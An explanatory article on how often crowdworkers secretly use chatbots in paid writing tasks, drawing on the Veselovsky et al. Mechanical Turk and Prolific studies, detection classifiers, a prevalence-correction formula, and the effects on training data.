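Data companies forbid workers to use AI because customers pay for human expertise. The first well-known attempt to measure how many crowdworkers use it anyway was *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, June 2023). The researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, $1 each to summarise a medical paper's abstract in about 100 words. They analysed 46 summaries by 44 people.

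The researchers had human summaries of the same abstracts from before ChatGPT, and asked ChatGPT to write others. They trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. It was right 99% of the time in testing, and 97% on abstracts it hadn't seen in training. It flagged 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as synthetic at a probability threshold of 50%, and 15 (33%) at a threshold of 98%. With so few summaries, the 95% confidence intervals were wide, at 31% to 61% for the first estimate and 20% to 45% for the second.

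Veselovsky and colleagues checked the classifier against recorded keystrokes, which it didn't use. Five people had typed their whole summary, and the classifier correctly labelled all five summaries as human-written. This is some evidence that it rarely flags human writing, but weak evidence, since five correct results can't rule out a false-positive rate as high as 45%. Among the pasted summaries, it usually flagged those that shared little text with the abstract, which suggests that people had pasted them from a chatbot.

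A larger follow-up took place the next month on Prolific, a platform popular with researchers. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated that 33% to 35% of 168 workers used a language model when the instructions didn't mention it. They then divided 720 workers among nine versions of the task, to see what would discourage them:

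| Estimated share using a language model | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Asked to use their own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Asked directly not to use one | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Directly asking workers not to use language models, combined with an obstacle to using them, cut use by nearly half. Politely asking for the workers' own words did little by itself. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used a model was unreliable. Of 31 who had left clear signs of use, such as text copied from ChatGPT's web page or an impossibly fast answer, only 11 admitted it.

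These figures come from a task that people found tedious and chatbots did well, and that paid about £10 an hour. They are also more than three years old. A lawyer earning $400 an hour has more to lose by cheating, but today's models can do much more of a lawyer's work, so the share of experts who cheat could be higher or lower.

### The limits of detection

A detector can estimate how common chatbot use is in a group more reliably than it can identify who did it. If it catches a known share of synthetic texts and wrongly flags a known share of human ones, then

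true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Veselovsky and colleagues used a correction of this kind for one of their estimates. A detector might catch 80% of synthetic texts and wrongly flag 5% of human ones. If it flags 27.5% of a batch, the true synthetic share is (0.275 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 30%, and about one in eight flagged workers would not have used a chatbot. If only 5% of workers used one, more than half of those flagged would be innocent, so dismissing everyone flagged would be a serious mistake.

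Both error rates also have to be accurate for the specific task. General-purpose detectors did badly in the first study, where GPTZero detected only six of ten ChatGPT summaries. The custom classifier worked because the researchers had summaries of the same abstracts from before ChatGPT. No such archive exists for a new kind of legal rubric. Workers can also ask a second chatbot to disguise the text. Blocking pasting makes cheating less convenient but also removes a useful sign of it. Detection is harder still when a worker reads a chatbot's answer and then writes their own, though anchoring may keep the two answers similar.

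Undisclosed chatbot use can make data worse by some measures but not others. In the follow-up, summaries flagged as synthetic kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31% for the others, but they were much more alike. Directly asking people not to use a model lowered keyword retention among the summaries that appeared human. Training on a capable model's responses often works better than training on people's, so a developer might not notice any harm on ordinary requests, though it would have paid a professional's rate for text that costs a few cents. The harm is likely to be greatest for stumpers, because the developer is paying for knowledge that models lack and a chatbot may make the same mistake the expert was supposed to correct.

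Annotators' use of chatbots also complicates research that compares human and synthetic data. If chatbots wrote 30% of the supposedly human responses, and the effect on the trained model is proportional, an experiment would find only 70% of the true difference between the two sources. Data collected before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, such as Anthropic HH and TL;DR, largely avoids this problem, but it is too old to be a good guide to what experts can contribute now.
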